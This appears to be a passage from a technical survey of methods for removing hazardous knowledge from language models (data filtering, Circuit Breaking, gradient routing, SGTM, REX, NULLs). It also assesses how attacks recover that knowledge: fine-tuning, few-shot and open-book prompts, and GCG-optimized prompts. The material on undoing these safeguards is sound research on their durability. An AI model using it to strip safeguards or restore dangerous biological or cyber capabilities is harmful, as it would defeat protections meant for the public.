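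The filtered models scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstract, though they had been close to guessing without it. Shumailov and colleagues had predicted this for any model that can still understand the text in its prompt. Filtering had removed documents on one part of biology, but the billions of remaining tokens were enough for the models to learn grammar, general science and how to find an answer in a text. *Deep Ignorance* compares the open-book test to using a search tool that always finds exactly the right page, with nothing misleading on it. The unfiltered model still scored slightly higher, perhaps because it could combine the abstract with what it already knew.

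The difficulty of the questions is unclear. The researchers wanted questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract, but they asked Claude for challenging, PhD-level questions that required deep understanding and solid background knowledge. The filtered models lacked much of that background and still performed nearly as well as the unfiltered model, so reading the abstract was probably enough to answer most questions.

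Filtered models with Circuit Breaking largely failed the open-book test, because the abstract is forget text, which triggers the disruption. Circuit Breaking thus appeared to complement filtering, which keeps the knowledge out of the weights but doesn't stop the model from using it in a prompt. However, no combination of the two withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book question, because fine-tuning undoes Circuit Breaking and the abstract then supplies what filtering had removed. The fine-tuning only has to restore the model's ability to read about biology, not teach it the subject. Fine-tuning on WikiText was enough to undo Circuit Breaking in the earlier test, so an attacker might not need hazardous papers for this step.

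This attack requires control of the weights. On a hosted model that users cannot fine-tune, the disruption would stay in place, though a prefix might still get past it.

Deep Ignorance responds to the open-book result by arguing that anyone who can search for the passage can also read it, so the model is likely to add little. The experiment did not test cases where this argument is weaker, such as tasks that require many papers, or users who don't know what to search for and leave the searching to an AI agent.

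The results could differ for larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more as the models grew. A larger filtered model might therefore fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart on closed-book questions. It would probably also make better use of a passage in the prompt, so the gap between its performance with and without a good prompt could widen.

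### Behaviour that takes no special knowledge

Few-shot prompts worked much better when the model was missing a different kind of training material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues also tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models that Maini and colleagues built in 2025, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text without toxic and harmful content. The attackers tried to make both models comply with harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply attempted to comply and whether it would be useful.

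The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one and considerably more vulnerable to few-shot prompts. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of its training documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. A few sample exchanges can fully demonstrate a tendency, but sixteen solved virology questions do not give the model the separate fact it needs to answer a seventeenth.

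Both models are small, and the researchers warn against assuming that leading models behave the same way. But the distinction matters for isolated capabilities, which can be of either kind. If a developer isolates a writing style, a prompt with a few samples may restore it even after perfect removal, and the filtered reference model should respond similarly to those samples.

### Filtering that leaves most of a skill in place

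The biology tests measure separate facts, while hacking depends much more on general programming ability, which developers want to keep. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and from its reinforcement learning environments, where a model practises tasks and earns rewards.

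The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The share of failed tasks doubled, but the filtered model could still do most of what the other version could, and it beat its predecessor.

Moonshot seems to have filtered only part of the training. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it removed material from mid-training, a late phase similar to annealing, and from reinforcement learning. The model may therefore have been trained on a good deal of security material earlier. Even a complete filter might have left much of the skill intact, since a model that can analyze how a program works can often work out how it fails. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing a model that would push the limits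 of what AI can do in cyberattacks.

Comparison with an unfiltered version shows the effect of Moonshot's measures, but developers of biological models have not always had such a version. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that fine-tuning the genome model Evo 2 on viral genomes left out of its training improved some dual-use capabilities, but that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed.

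Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a poor reference model for testing whether prompts can recover hacking ability, because it already succeeds at four out of five tasks that involve exploiting a flaw when simply asked, which leaves little to recover. Before using a filtered model as a reference, a tester has to check that it performs much worse than its unfiltered counterpart on plain questions, as the Deep Ignorance models did on the cloze subset.

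## Gradient routing and selective gradient masking: what is left after ablation

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, isolates a capability during training so the developer can delete it afterwards. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues refined the method into selective gradient masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025).

Gradient routing and selective gradient masking put some of the knowledge from unlabelled hazardous documents into the part of the model that is later deleted. Filtering cannot catch these documents. But with both methods, some of the knowledge ends up elsewhere in the model, where a prompt can still reach it. The two papers measured this remaining knowledge through prediction loss and fine-tuning, not prompt attacks.

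### How gradient routing works

Training repeats two steps. In the forward pass, the model reads text and predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the training program works back through the network from the prediction loss to compute a gradient for every weight, which shows how to change that weight to reduce the loss.

Gradient routing changes only the backward pass. The developer attaches a mask to chosen activations, with a value m that depends on the text. Each masked activation *a* then becomes

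m·*a* + (1 − m)·stop(*a*),

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but blocks gradients. The two terms always add up to *a*, so the mask has no effect on the prediction. In the backward pass only the first term carries a gradient, so the mask multiplies the gradient that reaches the weights behind *a* by m. If m is 1, those weights learn normally. If m is 0, they learn nothing through this activation, and if m is negative, they learn to predict the text worse. The whole network therefore helps to predict every text, but the developer decides which parts learn from it.

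To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. **Expand.** Add new, randomly initialised neurons to some of the layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch, with masks that limit what the original neurons in those layers learn from forget text.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune the model very briefly on retain text to repair the damage.

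The experiment with forest stories used an eight-layer model with 28 million weights and added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers. Each token's mask depended on how much more often the token occurred in forget stories than in retain stories. "The" is common in both, so the original neurons learned it normally. "Tree" occurs only in forget stories, so its mask was −0.75. "Bird" is about four times as common in forget stories, and its mask works out to about 0.27.

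The negative value may be a weakness because it trains the original neurons to predict "tree" badly, much as gradient ascent does. Some of the ablated model's poor performance might therefore be suppression, which prompts can often undo. Cloud and colleagues shared this concern, so they compared the ablated model with one that had never seen a forest story. On forget stories, the ablated model predicted the routed tokens better than the comparison model did, and the other tokens worse. Suppression of the routed tokens should have produced the opposite pattern.

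In the same comparison, which they call preliminary, the ablated model still predicted words like "tree" better than the filtered model, which had never been taught them. The ablated model may have retained only the knowledge that such words exist. The published samples are consistent with a small amount of remaining knowledge. Given an opening sentence about a big oak tree, the filtered model wrote about the oak as a character called Bob who goes to buy thread. The ablated model wrote broken sentences, but they mentioned birds flying about and squirrels on a branch. However, there are only two samples from each model, and the permitted stories may well mention squirrels too.

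### The SGTM update rule

The original masks do not fully confine what the model learns from forget text to the designated part. An MLP computes its activations as *a* = g(W₁*x*), where g is a fixed nonlinear function, and its output as W₂*a*. A mask on *a* blocks the gradient to W₁. The gradient for W₂ is the gradient at the output multiplied by *a*, so it does not pass through the mask. The outgoing weights of the original neurons therefore still learn from forget text, as do all the layers without masks. A commenter on the forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* suspected that earlier layers also learn the same material from gradients that flow back through the designated part.

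SGTM closes these routes for labelled text by masking the gradients of the weights themselves, in every layer. The developer assigns a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer to the forget part, θ_forget, and everything else to the retain part, θ_retain. The training text falls into three groups. With L for the loss and η for the learning rate, the rule is:

| Text | Forward pass | Change to θ_forget | Change to θ_retain |
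|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget text | Whole network | −η∇L | None |
| Labelled retain text | θ_forget set to zero | None | −η∇L |
| Unlabelled text | Whole network | −η∇L | −η∇L |

The model processes labelled retain text with θ_forget set to zero, so it learns to work without those parameters. After training, the developer sets θ_forget to zero permanently.

A toy example shows what happens to an unlabeled document. Suppose a model's score for one biology fact is r + f, where r is a weight in the retain part and f is a weight in the forget part. The correct score is 1, both weights start at 0, the loss is (1 − r − f)²/2 and the learning rate is 0.5. Each update adds half of the remaining error to every weight the document is allowed to change.

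| Step | Error before the step | r after | f after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled biology document | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Labelled biology document | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Unlabelled biology document | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Ablation | – | 0.125 | 0 |

The ablated model's score for the fact is 0.125. If a filter had removed the two labelled documents and missed the third, the error would still have been 1 when the model reached the third document. Even a model with r as its only weight would then have scored 0.5, four times the ablated model's score.

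### Absorption

The third step of the example illustrates what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled text builds useful features in the designated part of the network, which also help the model predict related unlabelled text. This reduces the error on that text, so the rest of the network has less to learn from it.

This account depends on the designated part being active when the model reads unlabelled text, and one of the comparisons in the forest-story experiment supports it. A method called DEMix gives forget and retain text separate MLPs and uses only one of them at a time. Whenever some forest stories were unlabelled, deleting the forget MLP did not make the model worse at them, because the retain MLP had learned them independently. Gradient routing did better than filtering in the same conditions. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* reports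 that, with half the forest stories labelled, gradient routing increased the loss on forest stories by about 0.5, compared with about 0.3 for filtering. It also made the model worse at the retain stories, and more so as the researchers routed more text. Roland and colleagues later found the same advantage over filtering with larger switchable modules and half the data labelled.

Absorption also seems to work when the labels cover only a small part of the subject. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-weight model and confined learning about the token "California" to one dimension of the activations that pass between layers. The other tokens most closely associated with that dimension included "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Los", none of which they had routed.

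Shilov and colleagues looked for the mechanism in a 64-million-weight model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. The forget part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. After training, they fed the model test stories with all the masks off and computed the size of each part's gradient relative to the size of its weights (‖∇L‖/‖θ‖). Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the forget part than English stories did. They also produced larger relative gradients in the forget part than in the retain part.

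In the retain part, however, gradients from the two languages were similar in size. This part is also far larger, so a small relative change could still store a lot of information. The gradients are good evidence that the model uses the forget part for unlabelled Spanish text, but they don't show how much Spanish ends up elsewhere. Absorption is also incomplete if the designated part is too small for the subject, because, as the forum post points out, the model then has to store some of the material in other weights.

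### How much leaks

To measure what ends up elsewhere, Shilov and colleagues deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled and asked how much ordinary training would have produced the same result. They define

leakage = N_equivalent / N_unlabelled,

where N_unlabelled is the number of unlabelled forget tokens in the SGTM run. N_equivalent is the number of forget tokens that an ordinary model, trained on the same retain data, would need in order to reach the same loss on forget text as the ablated model. They estimated it by training a series of ordinary models with increasing amounts of Spanish and interpolating between them.

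In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, which came to 144 million tokens. The ablated model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067,

or about 0.7%. For data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because a document that gets past the filter teaches the model as much as any other. For this model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million weights. Shilov and colleagues see this trend as encouraging for larger models, though all of theirs were tiny by current standards.

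A model with a leakage of 0.7% may have kept more than 0.7% of its Spanish. Models learn fastest at the beginning, when they pick up common words and basic grammar, so they learn far more from the first million tokens of a language than from a million later ones. At the training limit of 512 tokens per story, 965,000 tokens is nearly 1,900 full-length stories.

A prompt could reach this remainder because it is stored in the surviving weights. It would show up if a few Spanish sentences in the prompt helped the ablated model more than a filtered one. The remainder is also harder to guard than a switched-off module, because it is spread over weights that the model uses for English, so the developer can't remove it without further training.

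The leakage figure may understate how much Spanish a prompt could bring out. It is based on how well the model predicts ordinary Spanish stories, so it misses any knowledge the model has but doesn't use on such text. Ablation can also make the model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish tokens, which raises the loss even if some of the grammar is intact. Shilov and colleagues corrected this in their other results by training one adjustment per token in the vocabulary, but they left the correction out of the leakage measurements to simplify the comparison across model sizes. A Spanish prompt might have a similar effect to the correction, because it signals that Spanish words are likely to follow.

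In this experiment, training on either language also updated the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output. Ablation left these in place, so even the labelled Spanish stories could still affect the model afterwards. Because the measure divides by the unlabelled tokens alone, it counts everything that remains as an effect of the missing labels.

### Retraining on a few stories or papers

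Fine-tuning provides a different test, because knowledge that is only hidden tends to come back quickly.

Cloud and colleagues retrained each of their story models on 64 forest stories and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other forest stories. Gradient routing was the most robust method when some labels were missing, but filtering was the most robust with full labelling. After retraining, the gradient-routed model had a higher loss than the RMU model, but it had already been worse at forest stories before the ablation. When the researchers subtracted this earlier loss, the two methods tied. Retraining had undone most of RMU's effect, so gradient routing with perfect labels was no harder to reverse than a method that mostly suppresses knowledge. Applying RMU after the ablation worked better than either method alone.

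The virology experiment used a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights. The researchers routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, and trained the model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text and roughly half of WMDP's biology forget set. They then deleted those neurons, fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general text to repair the damage, and retrained it for 20 steps on two texts from the forget set. The table shows how much the loss rose compared with the model before ablation.

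| Text | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology papers | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| The same papers, without the 20 routed tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General educational text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Ablation alone hurt the model's predictions on general text even more than on biology text, so the first column is not evidence of selective removal. The second column is much better evidence. Loss on biology text rose by 0.182, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 17%, compared with 3% for general text. The rise is almost as large when the routed tokens are excluded, so the model lost more than its ability to predict those 20 words.

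This result is encouraging for such narrow labels, but it is unclear how much virology remained. The researchers did not train a filtered model for comparison, so the loss of a model that had never seen the papers is unknown. They also retrained on only two texts, and an attacker with more would presumably have closed more of the gap.

### Relearning biology after SGTM

Shilov and colleagues compared their method with filtering the training data. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to identify biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They trained one model without those articles (the weak filter) and another that also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment (the strict filter). They then fine-tuned every model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well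 as a model trained on the full dataset.

| Model | Steps to regain the baseline loss | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The Wikipedia dataset contains about 137 million biology tokens. The SGTM model needed about two thirds of that many to catch up, while the RMU model needed about a tenth. By this measure, relearning biology after SGTM was close to learning it for the first time.

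A generally weaker model might also take longer to learn, and the SGTM model was slightly worse than the filtered ones on general topics. To check for this, the researchers compared it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that had about the same general performance. In this comparison, the SGTM model took roughly as many steps as the weak-filter model, so general weakness does not explain most of the result.

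The same check produced the clearest sign of hidden knowledge. At the start of fine-tuning, the SGTM model's loss on biology fell faster than the weak filter's, before the two curves converged. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the model had lost some of its biology knowledge only superficially. Prompts are most likely to recover that part, because it seems to take little to bring back.

The robust configuration also has a serious drawback for anyone who wants to offer two versions of the model. Even before ablation, the model had learned biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing power. It had little biology knowledge to isolate, so its fine-tuning result is weaker evidence about removing a strong capability. In a looser configuration, biology text could also update the embeddings and the outgoing MLP weights that the developer keeps. The table expresses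 each model's biology loss as the share of ordinary training that would produce it.

| Model | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| SGTM, strict masking | 15% | 1% |
| SGTM, looser masking | 70% | 12% |
| Weak filter | – | 5% |
| Strict filter | – | 4% |

With looser masking, the full model is much more useful to a vetted biologist, but the ablated model keeps more biology than a filtered one. The fine-tuning tests covered only strict masking. A developer who wants both a capable full model and a safe ablated one would probably choose something closer to the looser masking, which leaves more biology in the ablated model that a prompt might recover.

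### Masking in a model that already has the knowledge

Gradient routing and SGTM both require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied SGTM's rule to models that had already learned the hazardous material. These were mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. The paper's method, REX, adds eight experts to every layer and lets hazardous text update only those. It also trains the router to send hazardous text to the new experts, which the developer later deletes.

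SGTM's rule did not remove much by itself. After the deletion, the Intern-S2 model's score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 83.4% to 68.4%, compared with 64.3% for the full method. The rule controls where new learning goes but does not erase knowledge already in the original experts, so Jin and colleagues finish with a light round of RMU on the remaining weights.

They then fine-tuned the finished models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material.

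| Model | Original | After deletion | After deletion and RMU | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% |

In two of the three models, fine-tuning brought the score back almost exactly to its level before RMU. This is probably because RMU only suppressed what remained after the experts were deleted, while the deletion had a lasting effect. When the researchers applied the same RMU treatment to the original Qwen3.5 without deleting any experts, fine-tuning brought its score back to 78.8%.

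They also report a much better figure of 42.8% for Qwen3.5, obtained by fine-tuning the model with the added experts still in place and then deleting them. A developer can do this, but someone who downloads the public model can't, because it no longer contains those experts. The 63.0% figure is therefore a better guide to what a user's own fine-tuning would restore.

Jin and colleagues did not try prompt attacks in their main experiments. Łucki and colleagues' attacks on RMU models suggest that a well-chosen prefix might also recover some of the suppressed knowledge without fine-tuning. Models like these would be a better first target for a prompt attack than SGTM's, since much more knowledge seems to have survived in their weights.

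### From relearning speed to prompts

Neither of the two papers on training from scratch reports an adversarial, few-shot or open-book test, even in its appendices. The closest test is the plain opening about the oak tree. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM models to be vulnerable when a user supplies dangerous information in the prompt, but they did not test this. They reason by analogy from the argument by Shumailov and colleagues and the open-book results for filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

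The prediction is plausible for a large model that can still read about the subject, but an ablated model may be worse at this than a filtered one. The filtered story model wrote fluently about its oak called Bob, whereas the ablated one lost its grammar, and a model that can't form sentences about a subject will probably make poor use of a passage on it. The SGTM models were also too small for a meaningful test, since Shilov and colleagues judged them incapable of useful results on benchmarks such as WMDP even without any removal.

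For prompts that supply no facts, slow relearning is the best evidence so far, though it is indirect. Fine-tuning after SGTM relies on the same surviving weights as a prompt does. The deleted neurons cannot recover, because their incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, which makes the gradients for those weights zero too. If the surviving weights contained a lot of biology that the model had merely stopped using, a little training should have restored it, as it did with RMU. Relearning was slow, so there is probably little for a prompt to recover. This reasoning has some empirical support, since Che and colleagues found that the success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of held-out prompt attacks.

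That correlation comes from models that developers modified after training, and it might not hold for ablated ones. Slow relearning can also have causes other than missing knowledge, such as the interleaved training in *DETER*.

The fine-tuning test also used far more text than a prompt could hold. Each step used 260,000 biology tokens, about 250 times the model's context of 1,024 tokens. The main result is the number of steps to full recovery, which would not show a small recovery that needed only a page of text, because that would have happened within the first step. Cloud and colleagues' test with 64 stories is closer in scale to a prompt, since the stories total at most about 16,000 tokens.

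The loss is also an average over thousands of articles. If ablation removed nearly all of a model's biology knowledge but left one dangerous procedure, the loss would be almost the same as if it had removed everything, and retraining the model on the subject could take just as long. A user might still get that procedure with the right question.

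## NULLs: an optimized prompt attack on an isolated body of text

Ghosal and colleagues ran the kind of test missing from the papers on gradient routing and SGTM. They isolated the Harry Potter books in a known set of neurons, disabled those neurons, and used GCG to search for prompts that would make the model reproduce the text. The attack was about as successful as it was against a model that had never been trained on the books.

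The models are called Natively Unlearnable LLMs, or NULLs. A "source" is any body of text that a developer may later want to remove, such as one article, everything from one publisher, or a cluster of documents on one topic.

### Backbone, sinks and masks

NULLs change only the MLPs of an ordinary transformer. Each MLP has two groups of neurons. The backbone neurons are active for every document, while the sink neurons form a large pool from which each source uses a small, fixed selection. To make that selection, the training program feeds the source's identifier into a pseudo-random number generator. The same identifier always gives the same mask *m*, so the program can rebuild the mask when it needs it. The output of the MLP is then

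output = W₂(*m* ⊙ *a*),

where *a* is the list of neuron activations and ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. The mask is 1 for the backbone and for the source's own sinks, and 0 for all other sinks.

In their largest test, Ghosal and colleagues treated each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles as a source. Every layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. About 75,000 articles therefore use each sink, but two articles share only 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks on average, so each article's combination of 100 is practically unique.

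Unlike gradient routing, this design lets the backbone learn from every document. The reason comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), which tried a scheme modelled on gradient routing that let repeated stories train only designated neurons. The resulting model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did, and deleting the designated neurons made its predictions worse still, because the other neurons had come to depend on them. In a NULL, the active sinks change from one source to the next, so the backbone cannot rely on any particular set.

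### Why source-specific facts settle in the sinks

The model separates out source-specific facts without labels because of interference, meaning that updates from other text partly erase what it has just learned. Every other document interferes with the backbone, but only the small share of sources that use the same neurons interfere with a source's sinks.

As a toy example of the effect, suppose the model's score for a fact is b + s, where b is a weight in the backbone and s is a weight in the source's sinks, and the correct score is 1. Each reading of the source adds a quarter of the remaining error to each weight. Before the next reading, other text erases 80% of b but only 5% of s.

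| Reading of the source | Error before | b after | s after | b before the next reading | s before the next reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Second | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Third | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| After many readings | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

Once the sinks hold most of the fact, little error is left for the backbone to learn from, and what it has already learned fades. With the sinks off, the score falls from 0.83 to 0.01. The backbone holds a larger share of the fact just after the model reads it, so a document that appears in the last steps of training might leave more in the backbone than one the model saw earlier.

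The experiments in *Memorization Sinks* fit this account. When a small model saw one story every 40 training steps, its loss on that story swung up and down under standard training as it repeatedly learned and forgot the story. With sinks, the swings were smaller and the loss stayed lower. In a related run with 100 repeated stories, the loss with the sinks removed began to rise late in training, probably because the backbone had memorized some of the text early on and then forgotten it.

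Removal was incomplete, however. In that run, the loss without sinks reached only about 66% of the level of a model that had not memorized the stories. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, dropping the sinks closed at least half the gap between memorized and unseen text, so a good deal of the wording could remain in the backbone. The researchers left attacks on this remainder to future work.

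On a quarter of Wikipedia, Ghosal and colleagues found that more overlap between articles' masks slightly widened the gap between a model with an article's sinks turned off and one retrained without that article. Giving each article more sinks while keeping the overlap constant let the model learn more facts but had no consistent effect on how well it could forget them.

### Masking a sink or zeroing it

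A source can be removed either by masking its sinks at inference or by permanently zeroing their weights. Ghosal and colleagues used only masking in their experiments.

Someone who has the model file can turn masked sinks back on, as with any switched-off module, though here they also need the mask generator and the source's identifier. Masking therefore protects a hosted model whose operator controls the masks, but not one with published weights.

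Zeroing would remove that option, but it would also take sinks from other sources. With the Wikipedia settings, zeroing one article's sinks removes an average of 1.25 of the 100 sinks from every other article, which is probably harmless. But about 55 such deletions would remove half the pool. Unless the pool is much larger, zeroing seems better suited to one large removal before release than to a steady stream of requests.

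Masking also requires a rule for choosing which sinks to use instead. In normal use, the system computes an average representation of the prompt, compares it with a stored representation of each source and activates the sinks of the closest match. In the "sink off" condition, it skips the target source and activates the sinks of the next closest one. The model therefore still runs with the backbone and the sinks of a related source, which may contain some information about the subject.

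A prompt can thus influence which sinks are active, unlike in Roland and colleagues' method, where only the operator controls the switches. If the operator has excluded the Harry Potter sinks, no prompt can select them. But an attacker could write a prompt that resembles another source and so activate that source's sinks, along with any passages from the books that the source quotes and its sinks have stored.

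### The Harry Potter experiment

For the attack, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on 3.8 billion tokens. Most of the text came from C4, a collection of web pages, which they grouped by meaning into 5,000 clusters. They put all seven Harry Potter books in one more cluster with its own sinks. They also trained a filtered reference model of the same size on the web pages alone.

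They began with plain tests. With the Harry Potter sinks on, the model predicted the books better than the reference model did. With the sinks off, it did about as well as the reference model. The result was the same on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions, which they scored by truth ratio:

TR = P(correct answer) / average P(wrong answers).

Each P is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which corrects for length, as the cloze score in *Deep Ignorance* does. If the correct answer gets 0.3 and the plausible wrong ones average 0.1, the truth ratio is 3. A fact counts as known if the ratio is above 1.

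The published samples show that even the full model, with the sinks on, had learned names and phrases rather than how to write a Harry Potter story. Prompted with the first sentence of the first book, it mentioned Hogwarts and Madame Maxime, but in sentences that made little sense. With the sinks off, the model produced dull but readable prose about a city council.

### The adversarial compression ratio

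Because an optimized prompt can encode its own answer, Ghosal and colleagues used the adversarial compression ratio (ACR) of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which compares the length of a passage with that of the prompt. For a model M and a passage y,

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|,

where x* is the shortest prompt that makes M output y exactly when it always picks the most probable next token, and |·| counts tokens. If the shortest prompt for a 24-token sentence has 6 tokens, the ratio is 4. If it has 30 tokens, the ratio is 0.8. Schwarzschild and colleagues normally count a passage as memorized if its ratio is above 1.

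Their procedure starts with five random tokens and runs up to 200 steps of GCG. If the resulting prompt produces the passage, the search starts again with one fewer token. If it doesn't, the search adds five tokens and allows 20% more steps. The search may miss a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio is a lower bound on the true one.

An optimized prompt can reveal text that a plain question misses. Schwarzschild and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget some of TOFU's invented authors. After 16 steps it could not answer any of the forgotten questions word for word, yet short optimized prompts still produced a considerable share of the answers. The researchers also tested a Llama-2 chat model that others had trained to forget Harry Potter. Nearly as much of the text was compressible after the unlearning as before. In a separate attack, the prompts contained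 no information about the answers and only pushed the model to respond. They drew out 57% of the correct responses before unlearning and 50% after it.

In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) likewise used automatically generated suffixes to extract distinctive details about Harry Potter from models that had appeared to unlearn them.

The NULL did much better. With the Harry Potter sinks off, its compression ratios were comparable to those of the reference model that had never trained on the books. If the backbone had kept much of the books' wording, GCG should have found shorter prompts for the NULL than for the reference model.

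Ghosal and colleagues did not report compression ratios for a model unlearned with a post-hoc method such as NPO, so the experiment doesn't show how much better NULLs resist this particular search than those methods do. An average ratio can also hide memorization. If 19 passages have a ratio of 0.5 and one has a ratio of 5, the average is only 0.725, though the model has clearly memorized one passage. The share of passages with a ratio above 1 would reveal it.

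### Relearning the books

The fine-tuning attack did include NPO. Ghosal and colleagues trained each model on part of the Harry Potter text and measured its loss on another part. NPO's effect disappeared within 10 steps. The NULL with its sinks off relearned the books at almost the same rate as the reference model.

This supports the prompt attack's result, since hidden knowledge tends to come back quickly under fine-tuning. It also covers knowledge beyond exact wording, since knowing the characters and style can lower loss on unseen passages.

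### Prompts that nobody tried

Ghosal and colleagues reported only one prompt attack, GCG. They did not try few-shot prompts, supplied passages, or conversations in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies.

Few-shot prompts could show whether a few paragraphs in the style of the books help the NULL more than they help the reference model. Given a passage in the prompt, both models should do about equally well if the removal was clean. But with only 1 billion weights each, trained on 3.8 billion tokens, both may be too poor at using text in the prompt for the comparison to mean much.

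Adaptive prompts can find what standard questions miss, as Microsoft Research points out in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), its summary of the study by Gupta and colleagues. A long conversation could also change which sinks are active in a NULL, because the system picks the one source closest to the whole context. Ghosal and colleagues leave prompts that span several sources to future work. GCG is poorly suited to exploring this effect because the choice of source changes abruptly, which gradients do not capture.

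Also, neither test used optimized prompts to search for facts. The GCG attack targeted exact wording, and the fill-in-the-blank questions used plain prompts. A model that had lost the sentences but kept the plot could pass the GCG test and still reveal the plot in response to an optimized prompt. Schwarzschild and colleagues' attack, which uses no information about the answers, would be a good way to check.

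Ghosal and colleagues tested the models straight after pre-training. A commercial model would be trained further to follow instructions, and how to do this without moving knowledge out of the sinks is an open question.

### Facts the model can infer

The Wikipedia experiment shows why a correct answer after removal doesn't always mean a leak. Ghosal and colleagues had GPT-5 turn factual sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions. They separated facts that appeared in several articles from facts that appeared in only one, then divided the single-article facts by whether a model retrained without the article still answered correctly.

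| Kind of fact | Where it appears | Retrained without the article | Article's sinks off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Several articles | Retained | Retained |
| Inferred | One article | Retained | Retained |
| Unique | One article | Lost | Lost |

Suppose only one article mentions that a small river flows into the North Sea. A model that has learned where the neighbouring rivers flow can probably infer this without using the article. Some facts in the "inferred" group may also be lucky guesses, since a truth ratio above 1 only means that the correct answer looks more plausible than the average wrong one.

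The retrained model's scores in the last two rows follow from how the researchers sorted the facts, so the evidence comes from the NULL's scores, which were not used in the sorting but followed the same pattern. Turning off an article's sinks removed facts the model could learn only from that article, but not those it could work out from elsewhere. NPO and gradient ascent, by contrast, damaged facts from related articles at about the same rate as facts from the target article.

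A prompt that mentions the neighbouring rivers could let a model infer a fact that had been classed as unique. The facts were sorted using plain questions, so a tester would have to give the same adversarial prompts to the retrained model before calling any recovered fact residual knowledge.

### From a source to a skill

Keeping shared facts helps when an author or publisher asks for a text to be removed, but it is a problem when the aim is to remove a hazardous skill. In a NULL, the backbone stores information that many sources repeat. If a developer treated each virology paper as its own source and then turned off the sinks for one of them, the model would keep everything that also appeared in the other papers. Even turning off the sinks for all of them could leave the field's common methods in the backbone, where a prompt could reach them.

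The developer would instead have to give all the relevant papers the same identifier before training, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the seven books. They leave open how to handle a request that does not match a source defined in advance. Mislabelled documents would also be a problem. In the small-scale tests of *Memorization Sinks*, isolation still worked when up to 10% of a text's repetitions had inconsistent identifiers, but it worked much less well at 50%.

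The Harry Potter result does not show whether a shared identifier would be enough for a skill. The web pages in the training data very likely included reviews and fan discussions of the books, and the reference model trained on those pages too. The match between the two models is good evidence that the NULL lost what the books had added, but not that it lost the whole subject. Textbooks, news reports and forum posts would likewise explain the methods of a hazardous field, so a developer would have to include them in the isolated source too.

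## GRAM: switchable modules for dual-use knowledge

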